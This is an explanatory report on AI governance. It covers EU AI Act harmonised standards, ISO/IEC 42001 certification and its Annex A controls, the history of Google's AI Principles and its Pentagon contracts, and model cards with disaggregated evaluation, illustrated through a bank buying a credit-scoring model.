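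Small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked companies may meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. Machinery is now covered almost entirely by its own product safety regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards should specify what counts as the "appropriate level of accuracy" required by Article 15. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission first asks one or more of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. It reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements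 it covers.

Under the presumption, a vendor can show that it followed the standard, and an authority that thinks the vendor hasn't satisfied the Act has to explain why. The authority can still prevail. The vendor remains free to use another method, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the Act.

Following a standard may be sensible, but it has no special legal effect until the Commission has accepted the standard and cited it in the Official Journal. Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, points out that the standards organisations could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

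This arrangement gives standards organisations considerable influence over what the law means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

The first standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, though many articles still use the draft's label, prEN 18286. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management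 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

These dates lend some support to the postponement. If the high-risk duties had started in August 2026 as planned, providers would have had no harmonised standard to follow.

EN 18286 supports only Article 17, on quality management. A vendor that follows it still has to show that the credit model meets Articles 9 to 15, for which CEN and CENELEC are preparing other standards. It is also not certain that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. Article 40 applies it to the requirements for high-risk systems, and quality management is in the next section of the Act. The Omnibus refers to a presumption for both sections, so providers can probably rely on the standard for Article 17,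 but this is open to dispute.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption because the Commission has not cited that standard in the Official Journal for the Act. The standard is also written for any organisation in the world that develops, provides or uses AI, and it leaves much of the choice of objectives and controls to the organisation. Article 17 of the Act requires a provider's quality management system to have particular contents, such as a strategy for complying with the Act, monitoring after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities. A company could be certified without having any of these in the form the Act requires.

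The legal presumption of conformity depends on following EN 18286, so even a certificate for that standard would not establish it. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system can keep its inventory, roles and audit routines and add what Article 17 requires. A bank buying a credit model should ask for the EU declaration of conformity if the vendor offers a certificate as proof that the model complies with the AI Act.

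## ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, but not for how well a particular model performs. A bank could meet every requirement with a mediocre credit-scoring model, as long as it measured the model's errors and acted when they exceeded limits it had set beforehand. An outside auditor can check whether the bank did these things and certify the bank if it did.

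### Who publishes the standard and whom it covers

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published the 51-page standard on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). They sell it, whereas the OECD, NIST and the EU provide their documents for free. Many people therefore know the standard only from articles by consultants and certifiers, some of which contain mistakes.

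The official text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is for organisations of any size and type that develop, provide or use AI systems. Each organisation has to determine its role in relation to its systems, because the role affects which requirements and controls apply. The role names can mislead readers who know the EU AI Act. ISO and IEC list "AI deployers" among the producers of AI, alongside developers and testers, while a deployer under the Act is closer to what ISO and IEC call an AI customer or user.

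### Clauses 4 to 10 as a cycle

Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting.

Clauses 4 to 6 cover planning. The organisation identifies what affects its AI work, such as laws, contracts and customers' expectations, and decides which activities the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides staff and money. The organisation then assesses risks and impacts and sets objectives. For example, the bank might aim to answer every complaint about a credit decision within ten working days.

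Clauses 7 and 8 cover the daily work. Staff need the right skills and must know the AI policy, and the organisation has to keep its documents up to date. It applies its controls and monitors the products and services it buys. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) explains that the organisation also repeats its assessments at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes. A new version of the credit model would probably count as such a change.

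Under Clause 9, the organisation measures how its management system performs, though the IAPP points out that the organisation may choose what to measure. It also carries out internal audits, using either outsiders or employees who do not run the system, and top management reviews the results.

Clause 10 deals with correcting a "nonconformity", which is a failure to meet a requirement. A corrective action removes the cause so that the failure does not happen again. Suppose an internal audit at the bank finds that 30 of 200 decisions to overrule the model lack a written reason. Filling in the 30 reasons would repair the records, but the bank also has to find out why they were missing. If the software lets loan officers leave the reason field blank, the bank can make it compulsory and check at the next audit whether that worked.

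ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with other ISO management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. ISO and IEC call this shared layout the "harmonized structure", a term unrelated to harmonised standards under EU law. A company with an information security system can extend its risk register and audit routine to AI instead of building new ones.

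### From impact assessment to Statement of Applicability

ISO and IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can cover a missed sales target as well as a wrongly refused loan. They define an AI system impact assessment more narrowly, as a formal, documented process that examines effects on individuals, groups and societies. Like the OECD's due diligence, it mainly concerns effects on the bank's applicants rather than on the bank itself.

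The impact assessment comes after the risk assessment in the text, but ISO and IEC say that the order of the requirements is not an order of work. Since the results of the impact assessment feed into the risk assessment, it makes sense to do it first. At the bank, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. **Set risk criteria.** The bank decides that no single cause may lead to more than ten wrongful refusals a month.
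2. **Assess the impact.** A team considers how the bank uses the credit model, how staff might foreseeably misuse it and whom it affects. It finds that the model may underrate self-employed people because their income varies from month to month. Some of those it refuses might turn to more expensive lenders.
3. **Assess the risk.** Loan officers re-examine a sample of past refusals. From this sample, the bank estimates that it wrongly refuses 40 self-employed applicants a month, four times its limit.
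4. **Choose a treatment.** The bank could stop using the model for self-employed people, but it prefers to reduce the risk. Officers will examine twelve months of bank statements before refusing anyone who is self-employed. In a trial, the estimate falls to eight wrongful refusals a month.
5. **Compare the controls with Annex A**, the standard's reference list. The bank notices that its officers have no way to report that the model keeps misjudging a certain group, so it creates one.
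6. **Write the Statement of Applicability.** The bank lists all the controls, with its reasons for applying or omitting each one.

The fifth step follows from Clause 6.1.3, which Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025) quotes. The organisation first determines the controls it needs, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not omitted a necessary one. Starting from Annex A would be easier, but the organisation might miss a risk that the annex does not address.

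StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's models, provides an example of risk treatment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, StackAware transferred part of the risk of copyright lawsuits to OpenAI, which promises in its terms to cover certain claims against customers. To reduce the risk of sensitive information reaching other OpenAI customers, StackAware chose a version of ChatGPT that does not train on users' inputs and told its staff to opt out of such training elsewhere as far as possible. It accepted some of the remaining risk.

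A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on the impact assessment. A draft that NIST compared with its own framework included headings on allocating responsibilities, approval, recording and reporting, and later monitoring and review. For the bank, this would mean deciding in advance who signs the assessment and when to reopen it. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require organisations to follow ISO/IEC 42005, but auditors are expected to know it.

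### The 38 controls of Annex A

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups. This count comes from a NIST table that matches its framework with the final draft of the standard, control by control.

| Group | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies and its review |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Roles, and a way for staff to report concerns |
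| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing resources and staff |
| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | The assessment process, its records, and effects on individuals, groups and society |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Development goals, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation and event logs |
| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | The acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data |
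| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Information for users, reports from outsiders and communication about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Responsible use, and use for the intended purpose |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | The division of responsibilities, suppliers and customers |

Secondary accounts of the controls need checking. Gierl's article *ISO 42001* (2026) also gives a total of 38, but its group sizes add up to only 27. It lists human oversight as control A.8.4, which is the communication of incidents in NIST's table. None of the 38 control titles mentions human oversight, so an organisation has to include it under a broader control, such as the one on processes for responsible use. A company that copies its numbering from an article could produce a Statement of Applicability that does not match the standard.

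Annex B explains how to implement each control. ISO and IEC class Annexes A and B as "normative", meaning they belong to the standard proper, but an organisation may still leave out an Annex A control if it can justify the omission, and it may add controls of its own. Annexes C and D are informative. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, which can help a team that does not know where to begin, and Annex D discusses how to use the management system in different sectors.

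### Two entries in a Statement of Applicability

Suppose the bank buys its credit-scoring model, does not modify it and develops no other AI. Two entries in its Statement of Applicability might look like this:

| Field | A.9.2 Processes for responsible use of AI systems | A.6.2.3 Documentation of AI system design and development |
|---|---|---|
| Applied? | Yes | No |
| Justification | Loan officers might overrule the model inconsistently, or approve whatever it proposes | The bank designs and develops no AI systems. Its contract obliges the vendor to keep this documentation |
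| Reference | Lending procedure, version 3 | AI inventory; vendor contract, section 8 |
| Owner | Head of lending | Head of purchasing |

For the first control, the auditor would want to see more than the lending procedure. Gierl, of the certifier Schellman, says auditors ask for logs, records of cases staff passed to a superior, and proof that staff have learned to review and overrule the system. An auditor might pick 25 overruled scores from the log and check whether each has a written reason and whether the officer had the authority to decide.

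The auditor would check whether the bank's justification for omitting the control is true. The AI inventory should contain no system that the bank built itself, and the auditor might ask the bank's data analysts whether the inventory is complete. If one of them had retrained the credit model on the bank's own loans, the bank would have done development work and could no longer omit the control on these grounds. The auditor would also read the contract. According to Gierl, contracts with AI suppliers often lack a right to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents, and terms for ending the contract or getting data back.

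The bank could not use the same reason to omit the whole life-cycle group, because the group also covers deployment and monitoring, which the bank does itself.

### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

The company first chooses the scope, which can be the whole organisation, one department or a few products. A narrow scope usually means less work, but the certificate then covers less.

The audit has two stages. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, describes stage 1 as a readiness assessment. The auditors examine the documents, the scope, management's commitment and the design of the controls, and point out gaps. In stage 2 they check whether the company has put the system into practice and whether it works. At the bank, the auditors would check in stage 1 that there is a procedure for overruling the model, and in stage 2 whether the loan officers follow it.

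A certificate lasts three years. The certifier usually returns once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the company needs a full audit to renew. Amazon Web Services reports that it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

Since July 2025, certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent.

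Several of the rules protect the auditors' independence. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses, but only with generic, publicly available material.

Auditors need at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of audit training. A team leader must have taken part in at least three earlier audits. Until the end of 2027, experience with information security audits can count instead, because few people had audited AI management systems when the rules appeared. A certificate may therefore come from a team whose leader has little experience with this standard.

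Certifiers must also ask before the audit whether the client wants to withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their job without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the client gives them access. Every certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and make clear that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified.

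### Two certificates with different scopes

Two published certificates show how much the scope matters. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is for Automation Anywhere, an American company that sells software for automating office work. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) is for the Danish software company Auditdata.

| | Automation Anywhere | Auditdata |
|---|---|---|
| What the scope covers | AI-based automation products and services for customers, including AI agents, the company's own models and models from other companies | Use of AI to support software development, operation and improvement, in consulting and for internal processes |
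| Statement of Applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Version 02, 12 March 2026 |
| Certification decision | 21 October 2025 | 9 April 2026 |
| Valid until | 21 October 2028 | 8 April 2029 |

Automation Anywhere and Auditdata both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the scopes differ. Automation Anywhere's covers the AI it sells. Auditdata's, as worded, covers how its staff use AI in their own work, so a customer who wants to know how the company manages the AI in its products would have to ask separately. Auditdata's certificate is not misleading, because the scope is printed on it, but a logo on a website would not show the difference.

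The broader scope refers to software hosted on cloud servers that Automation Anywhere manages, so it does not appear to cover copies that customers run on their own machines. Both certificates also state that they do not extend to the products themselves, and Automation Anywhere's states that none of its products, processes or services are certified.

The scopes that large technology companies choose vary just as much. AWS's original certification in November 2024 covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Google's page on the ISO/IEC standard lists all of Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace, along with the Gemini app. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. A customer should therefore check that the scope includes the exact product it plans to buy.

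### Uptake, cost and time

Nobody seems to know exactly how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows that ISO's annual survey of certificates for 2024 covered 16 standards, but not this one. NovelVista, a training company, cites an estimate of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026, but this is weak evidence because the figure comes from unnamed industry compilations. Even ten times that number would be small next to the 96,709 certificates that the ISO survey counted for ISO/IEC 27001.

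Some of the most important AI companies are certified. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, and Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA also names OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and IBM. AWS and Anthropic were first audited and certified before ISO/IEC 42006 introduced special rules for certifiers. Britain's national accreditation service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, only in January 2026.

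Reliable figures on cost are just as scarce. The price depends heavily on the length of the audit, which NSAI calculates from the number of employees involved in the AI lifecycle and then adjusts for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses, regulated sectors and dependence on suppliers. A small company with a single high-risk system could therefore pay for more audit time than its size suggests. It must also pay for its own staff's work and perhaps for a consultant. Bologa expects large companies to absorb these costs but says small vendors may struggle.

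The consultancy E Com Security Solutions advertises complete support, from the first assessment to the stage 2 audit, "typically completed within 2 weeks". This would worry a careful buyer, because a company can write policies in two weeks but can hardly collect enough records to show that people follow them.

The published certificates give firmer dates, but only for the last part of the process. Auditdata received its certificate four weeks after the date of its Statement of Applicability, and Automation Anywhere received its certificate about four and a half months after its own statement. Both companies must have spent time before that choosing and introducing their controls.

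### Adoption as a European standard

The European standards organisation CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, on 13 March 2026 without changing the text. National standards bodies in 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

Very little changes for companies. The "EN" in the name does not give the standard the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 has under the AI Act. A customer could easily confuse the two standards, because both are European standards from 2026 about managing AI.

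The 2023 text is still the first edition, and neither ISO nor IEC appears to have announced a revision. ISO normally reviews its standards within five years, so a review should begin by 2028.

### Process and safe systems

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that it certifies a process rather than the safety of AI systems. Bologa points out that certification does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT, prevent the misuse of Anthropic's Claude, or show that Google's Gemini is free of bias. The IAPP adds that the standard is "light on detail" and contains no guiding principles on the use of AI.

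Like NIST's framework, the standard sets no thresholds. An auditor could question a bank for accepting 100 wrongful refusals a month instead of ten, but the standard gives no maximum. NIST's table matches its fairness subcategory only with two of the standard's controls on assessing impacts, so an organisation could satisfy both controls by documenting a serious bias and its reasons for accepting it.

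Supporters reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that rigid regimes like the EU AI Act struggle to keep pace with the technology, while standards gave his company structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. He has a point about numerical limits, because an accuracy figure from 2023 would be useless for most of today's models. That explains why the standard contains no limits, but it doesn't show that a certified company has chosen good ones.

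A better defence is that bad processes also cause harm, and testing a model would not reveal them. An audit can find such faults, and the company then has to correct their causes to keep its certificate. Anthropic presents its certificate as independent validation that it has a framework to identify, assess and reduce risks. This provides considerably more assurance than a company's own statement that it follows the NIST framework.

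The audit has its own limits, however. The client chooses the scope and pays the certifier, and auditors can examine only a sample of the records. ISO and IEC note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The certificate is also least informative for the most powerful models. No control title in Annex A mentions AI agents or dangerous capabilities, so whether a developer tests for them depends on its own risk assessment. Most of the evidence so far on whether certified companies do less harm comes from older ISO standards.

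A bank whose vendor offers a certificate can ask for the Statement of Applicability listed on the certificate. The vendor may refuse to share the whole document, but it should at least be able to say which controls it left out and why.

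## Google's AI Principles as an example of a company's own rules

Google alone writes, interprets and changes its AI Principles, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on an outside auditor. In June 2018, the company named four kinds of AI application it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed that list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the US military use its AI models for classified work.

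### Project Maven and the text of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Google supplied some of the technology. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which The Next Web values at only a few million dollars. Days later, on 7 June, chief executive Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles.

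Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products and affect its business decisions. Under the seven objectives, AI should:

1. Be socially beneficial. Google would go ahead where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.
3. Be built and tested for safety.
4. Be accountable to people, with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal.
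5. Incorporate privacy design principles, such as notice and consent.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with the principles. Google would consider a technology's main purpose, how unique it was, the scale of its effects and Google's own part in the work.

Google also said it would not design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
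- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of human rights and international law

The item on overall harm was hardly a prohibition, because Google allowed itself to proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three had no such exception, but their wording left much open to interpretation. For example, the weapons ban may not have covered Project Maven, because the software analysed images and did not fire weapons.

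Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

### How Google applied the principles internally

Google set up three groups to review projects, products and deals, according to 9to5Google. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technical matters, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

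Google's *AI Principles review process* explains that any team can ask for a review. The reviewers identify the relevant principles, analyse the possible benefits and harms, consult specialists in fields such as privacy and security, and apply precedents from earlier decisions. They can approve a project, approve it with conditions or reject it. Executives decide when a new application might affect several product areas, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

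Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. As a result, it changed some of its research on visual speech recognition, which works out what people are saying from video. It also held back a general-purpose facial recognition tool for other developers until it had worked through what it called "important technology and policy questions".

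Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes a later case in which reviewers weighed the harms and benefits of AI that generates photorealistic images of people. Such images could spread misinformation, but they could also help small businesses make advertisements. Google decided to offer the technology with strict testing and filters. It carried out more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before.

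These accounts come from Google, and the totals don't show how often reviewers rejected a project. There is some evidence, however, that the principles cost Google business. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

### The external council of 2019

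In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) with eight members. The council could report on whether projects violated the principles but could not veto projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). One member, Joanna Bryson, recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that she expected to spend a full day of the first meeting testing a draft policy on facial recognition, which was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from her.

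The meeting never took place. The appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, caused public controversy, and more than 2,300 Google employees signed a petition. Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it, according to Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy*. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

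### The text of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The full text, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together".

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Seven objectives and four excluded areas | Three principles with eleven sub-points |
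| Weapons | Excluded if injury is the principal purpose or implementation | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Technologies whose purpose contravenes them are excluded | Oversight and due diligence should align with them |
| Benefits and risks | Proceed if likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same test |
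| People affected | Feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback |
| Intellectual property | Not mentioned | Respect for intellectual property rights |

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and international bodies had published common frameworks, and Google now based its progress report on NIST's. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI, arguing that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

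These reasons might justify new principles, but Google never mentions in the post that it removed the four exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred to the post (Fortune, 2025). Google therefore gave no specific reason for dropping individual exclusions, such as the one on surveillance.

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Turner objects to Hassabis' later assurance to staff that "nothing's changed about our principles". Hassabis is right to the extent that the 2018 text already weighed benefits against risks. But that text also contained exclusions that applied regardless of the benefits, and Google has removed them.

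### Military contracts since the change

By December 2025 the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that runs on Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified work, IBTimes UK reports.

The classified work followed in April through an amendment to an existing contract worth about $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The Pentagon may reportedly use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Google has not confirmed the terms, and that phrase came from a single anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, in a public statement quoted in Washington Examiner's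 *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

The contract reportedly includes a sentence that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, added that Google would have to remove any technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use the government wanted.

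In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If so, Google's reviewers can still stop a project even without a written ban on weapons.

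Refusing the Pentagon's general terms would have been riskier. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. In May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

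Staff protested again, but in smaller numbers. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the classified contract before Google agreed to it, and the total later rose to about a thousand, compared with roughly 4,000 for the Maven petition. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists after the Maven protests, which made it harder to organise.

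Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reported in June that a director had resigned over the contracts. The engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on AI for electricity grids, resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, relays a BBC report in which Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned, says Google seems to have no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI and to know little about that use. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes compliance with its AI Principles.

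### The principles in 2026

Google does not appear to have revised the text again. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, found the opening words on bold innovation unchanged in a copy from 24 September (*Develop AI with bold innovation mandate*, 2026). It checked only that clause, so a small change elsewhere is possible.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) concentrates on testing. One team alone carried out more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which specialists tried to make Google's products misbehave. Google also gives outside evaluators and the UK AI Security Institute access to its models. These outside testers can find dangerous capabilities, whereas Google planned for the 2019 council to judge whether projects were consistent with the principles.

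A forum at DeepMind approves model releases, and other reviewers examine applications before launch. A council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term risks of more advanced AI. Google's governance overview does not describe how the company reviews contracts with customers, although the original review system covered deals. In August, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, which raised fears about the team's independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

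### Normal upkeep or a broken promise?

Google can argue that revising the principles was normal upkeep. In 2018 it promised to adapt its approach as it learned, and by 2023 it had added "this list may evolve" to the four exclusions. The OECD and NIST also revise their documents. A list written in 2018, when Google was mostly deciding on individual applications, may not suit a model that can write a letter or analyse intelligence. It is also reasonable to think that a democratic government should be able to buy good technology for its defence.

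Critics reply that a pledge matters only when keeping it requires giving something up. Turner argues that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't later talk themselves out of it. The old policy had become expensive by the time of the new contracts. Turner quotes a March 2026 news report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up Project Maven.

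The 2018 pledge did constrain Google to some degree. It lasted more than six years and, if Turner is right, Google lost a chance at a very large contract because of it. But it constrained Google only as long as its leaders wanted it to. Outsiders should therefore read such a pledge as a description of current policy, which may change without much warning. The upkeep argument would also be more convincing if Google had publicly explained why each exclusion was out of date.

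### Lessons for other companies

The most useful lesson is that a prohibition is harder to override than a balancing test. Suppose a vendor offers a bank a credit model that uses records of pharmacy purchases and would save €2 million a year in unpaid loans. If the bank's policy forbids the use of health data in lending, an analyst can reject the offer at once, and anyone who disagrees has to get the policy changed first. If the policy instead permits the use of data when the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, the bank has to weigh the €2 million against a harm to sick applicants that is much harder to quantify, and a manager who wants the deal has a good chance of winning the argument.

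Prohibitions also have weaknesses. The same ban might stop the bank from offering easier terms to a borrower who has fallen ill. A ban also covers only what its wording describes. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so even under the 2018 text Google could have argued that injury was not Gemini's "principal purpose". A company will probably do best with a few narrow bans on things it never wants to do and a balancing test for everything else.

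A balancing test also requires information. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms if it doesn't know what the Pentagon uses Gemini for. Under a contract that allows any lawful purpose, the company can assess the deal when it signs but may never learn enough to reassess it. A vendor that relies on such a test should limit the permitted uses in the contract or require the customer to report them.

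The company should also decide who may change its rules. At Google, the leaders who stood to gain from new contracts could also remove the exclusions that blocked those contracts. Turner proposed a seven-seat review body, with only two seats for the cloud division that sells to the Pentagon. The body would have advised on contracts in private, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed when executives overruled it. Executives could not have dissolved the body without advance notice. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them but says he never received their assessment. Nobody knows how well the body would have worked, but it would have left decisions to management while making it harder for management to make them quietly.

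A smaller company can get part of this benefit with little effort by requiring a written notice for every change to its rules. The notice should quote any deleted passage, give the reason for deleting it and name the person who approved the change. Google's 2025 announcement did none of this for the four exclusions, so readers had to compare the two texts to find out what was missing.

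## Model cards and what they record

A model card describes a single model's intended use, test results and limits, whereas Google's AI Principles apply to the whole company. Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018), four months after the principles appeared. They recommended a card of one or two pages for every model that a developer releases.

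Buyers of AI models had nothing like the datasheet for an electronic component, which shows how the component performs under different test conditions, so they often learned about systematic errors only after the errors had hurt someone. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women.

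### The nine sections

The table lists the nine sections, the question each one answers, and who would most need the answer when a bank buys a credit-scoring model.

| Section | Question | Main reader at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, which version is it, and where can users send questions? | The analyst who keeps the AI inventory |
| Intended use | What is the model for, and what should nobody use it for? | Purchasing staff, before they sign |
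| Factors | Which groups, devices or surroundings could change its performance, and which of these did the developers test? | The fair-lending officer |
| Metrics | How did the developers measure performance, at which cut-off score and with how much uncertainty? | The staff who validate the model |
| Evaluation data | What data did they test it on, and why? | The same staff, who must judge whether the data resemble the bank's applicants |
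| Training data | What did the model learn from? | Anyone looking for the cause of a bias |
| Quantitative analyses | How well did the model do for each group and combination of groups? | The fair-lending officer |
| Ethical considerations | Does it use sensitive data, whom could it harm, and what did the developers do about that? | The managers who decide on the purchase |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested? | The staff who monitor the model |

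Mitchell and colleagues also intended model cards for outsiders, such as policymakers and people who want to challenge a model's decision. But an applicant who is refused a loan will rarely see a vendor's model card unless the bank passes it on.

In the section on factors, developers should list everything that might affect performance, say which of these factors they report, and explain any difference. A developer who suspects that a face detector works less well on dark skin, but has no test photos labelled by skin type, has to say so. The section on training data is much more lenient. Companies may withhold proprietary data and give only basic details, such as how the data are distributed across groups.

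### Disaggregated evaluation

The most important part of the proposal is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. In an invented example, the bank tests the credit model on 10,000 past loans whose outcomes it already knows. A false positive is a borrower who repaid although the model predicted a default.

| | Borrowers born in the country | Borrowers from abroad | All |
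|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 8,500 | 900 | 9,400 |
| Repaid, but the model predicted default | 255 | 162 | 417 |
| Defaulted | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Defaulted, but the model predicted repayment | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 81.8% | 94.6% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 18% | 4.4% |

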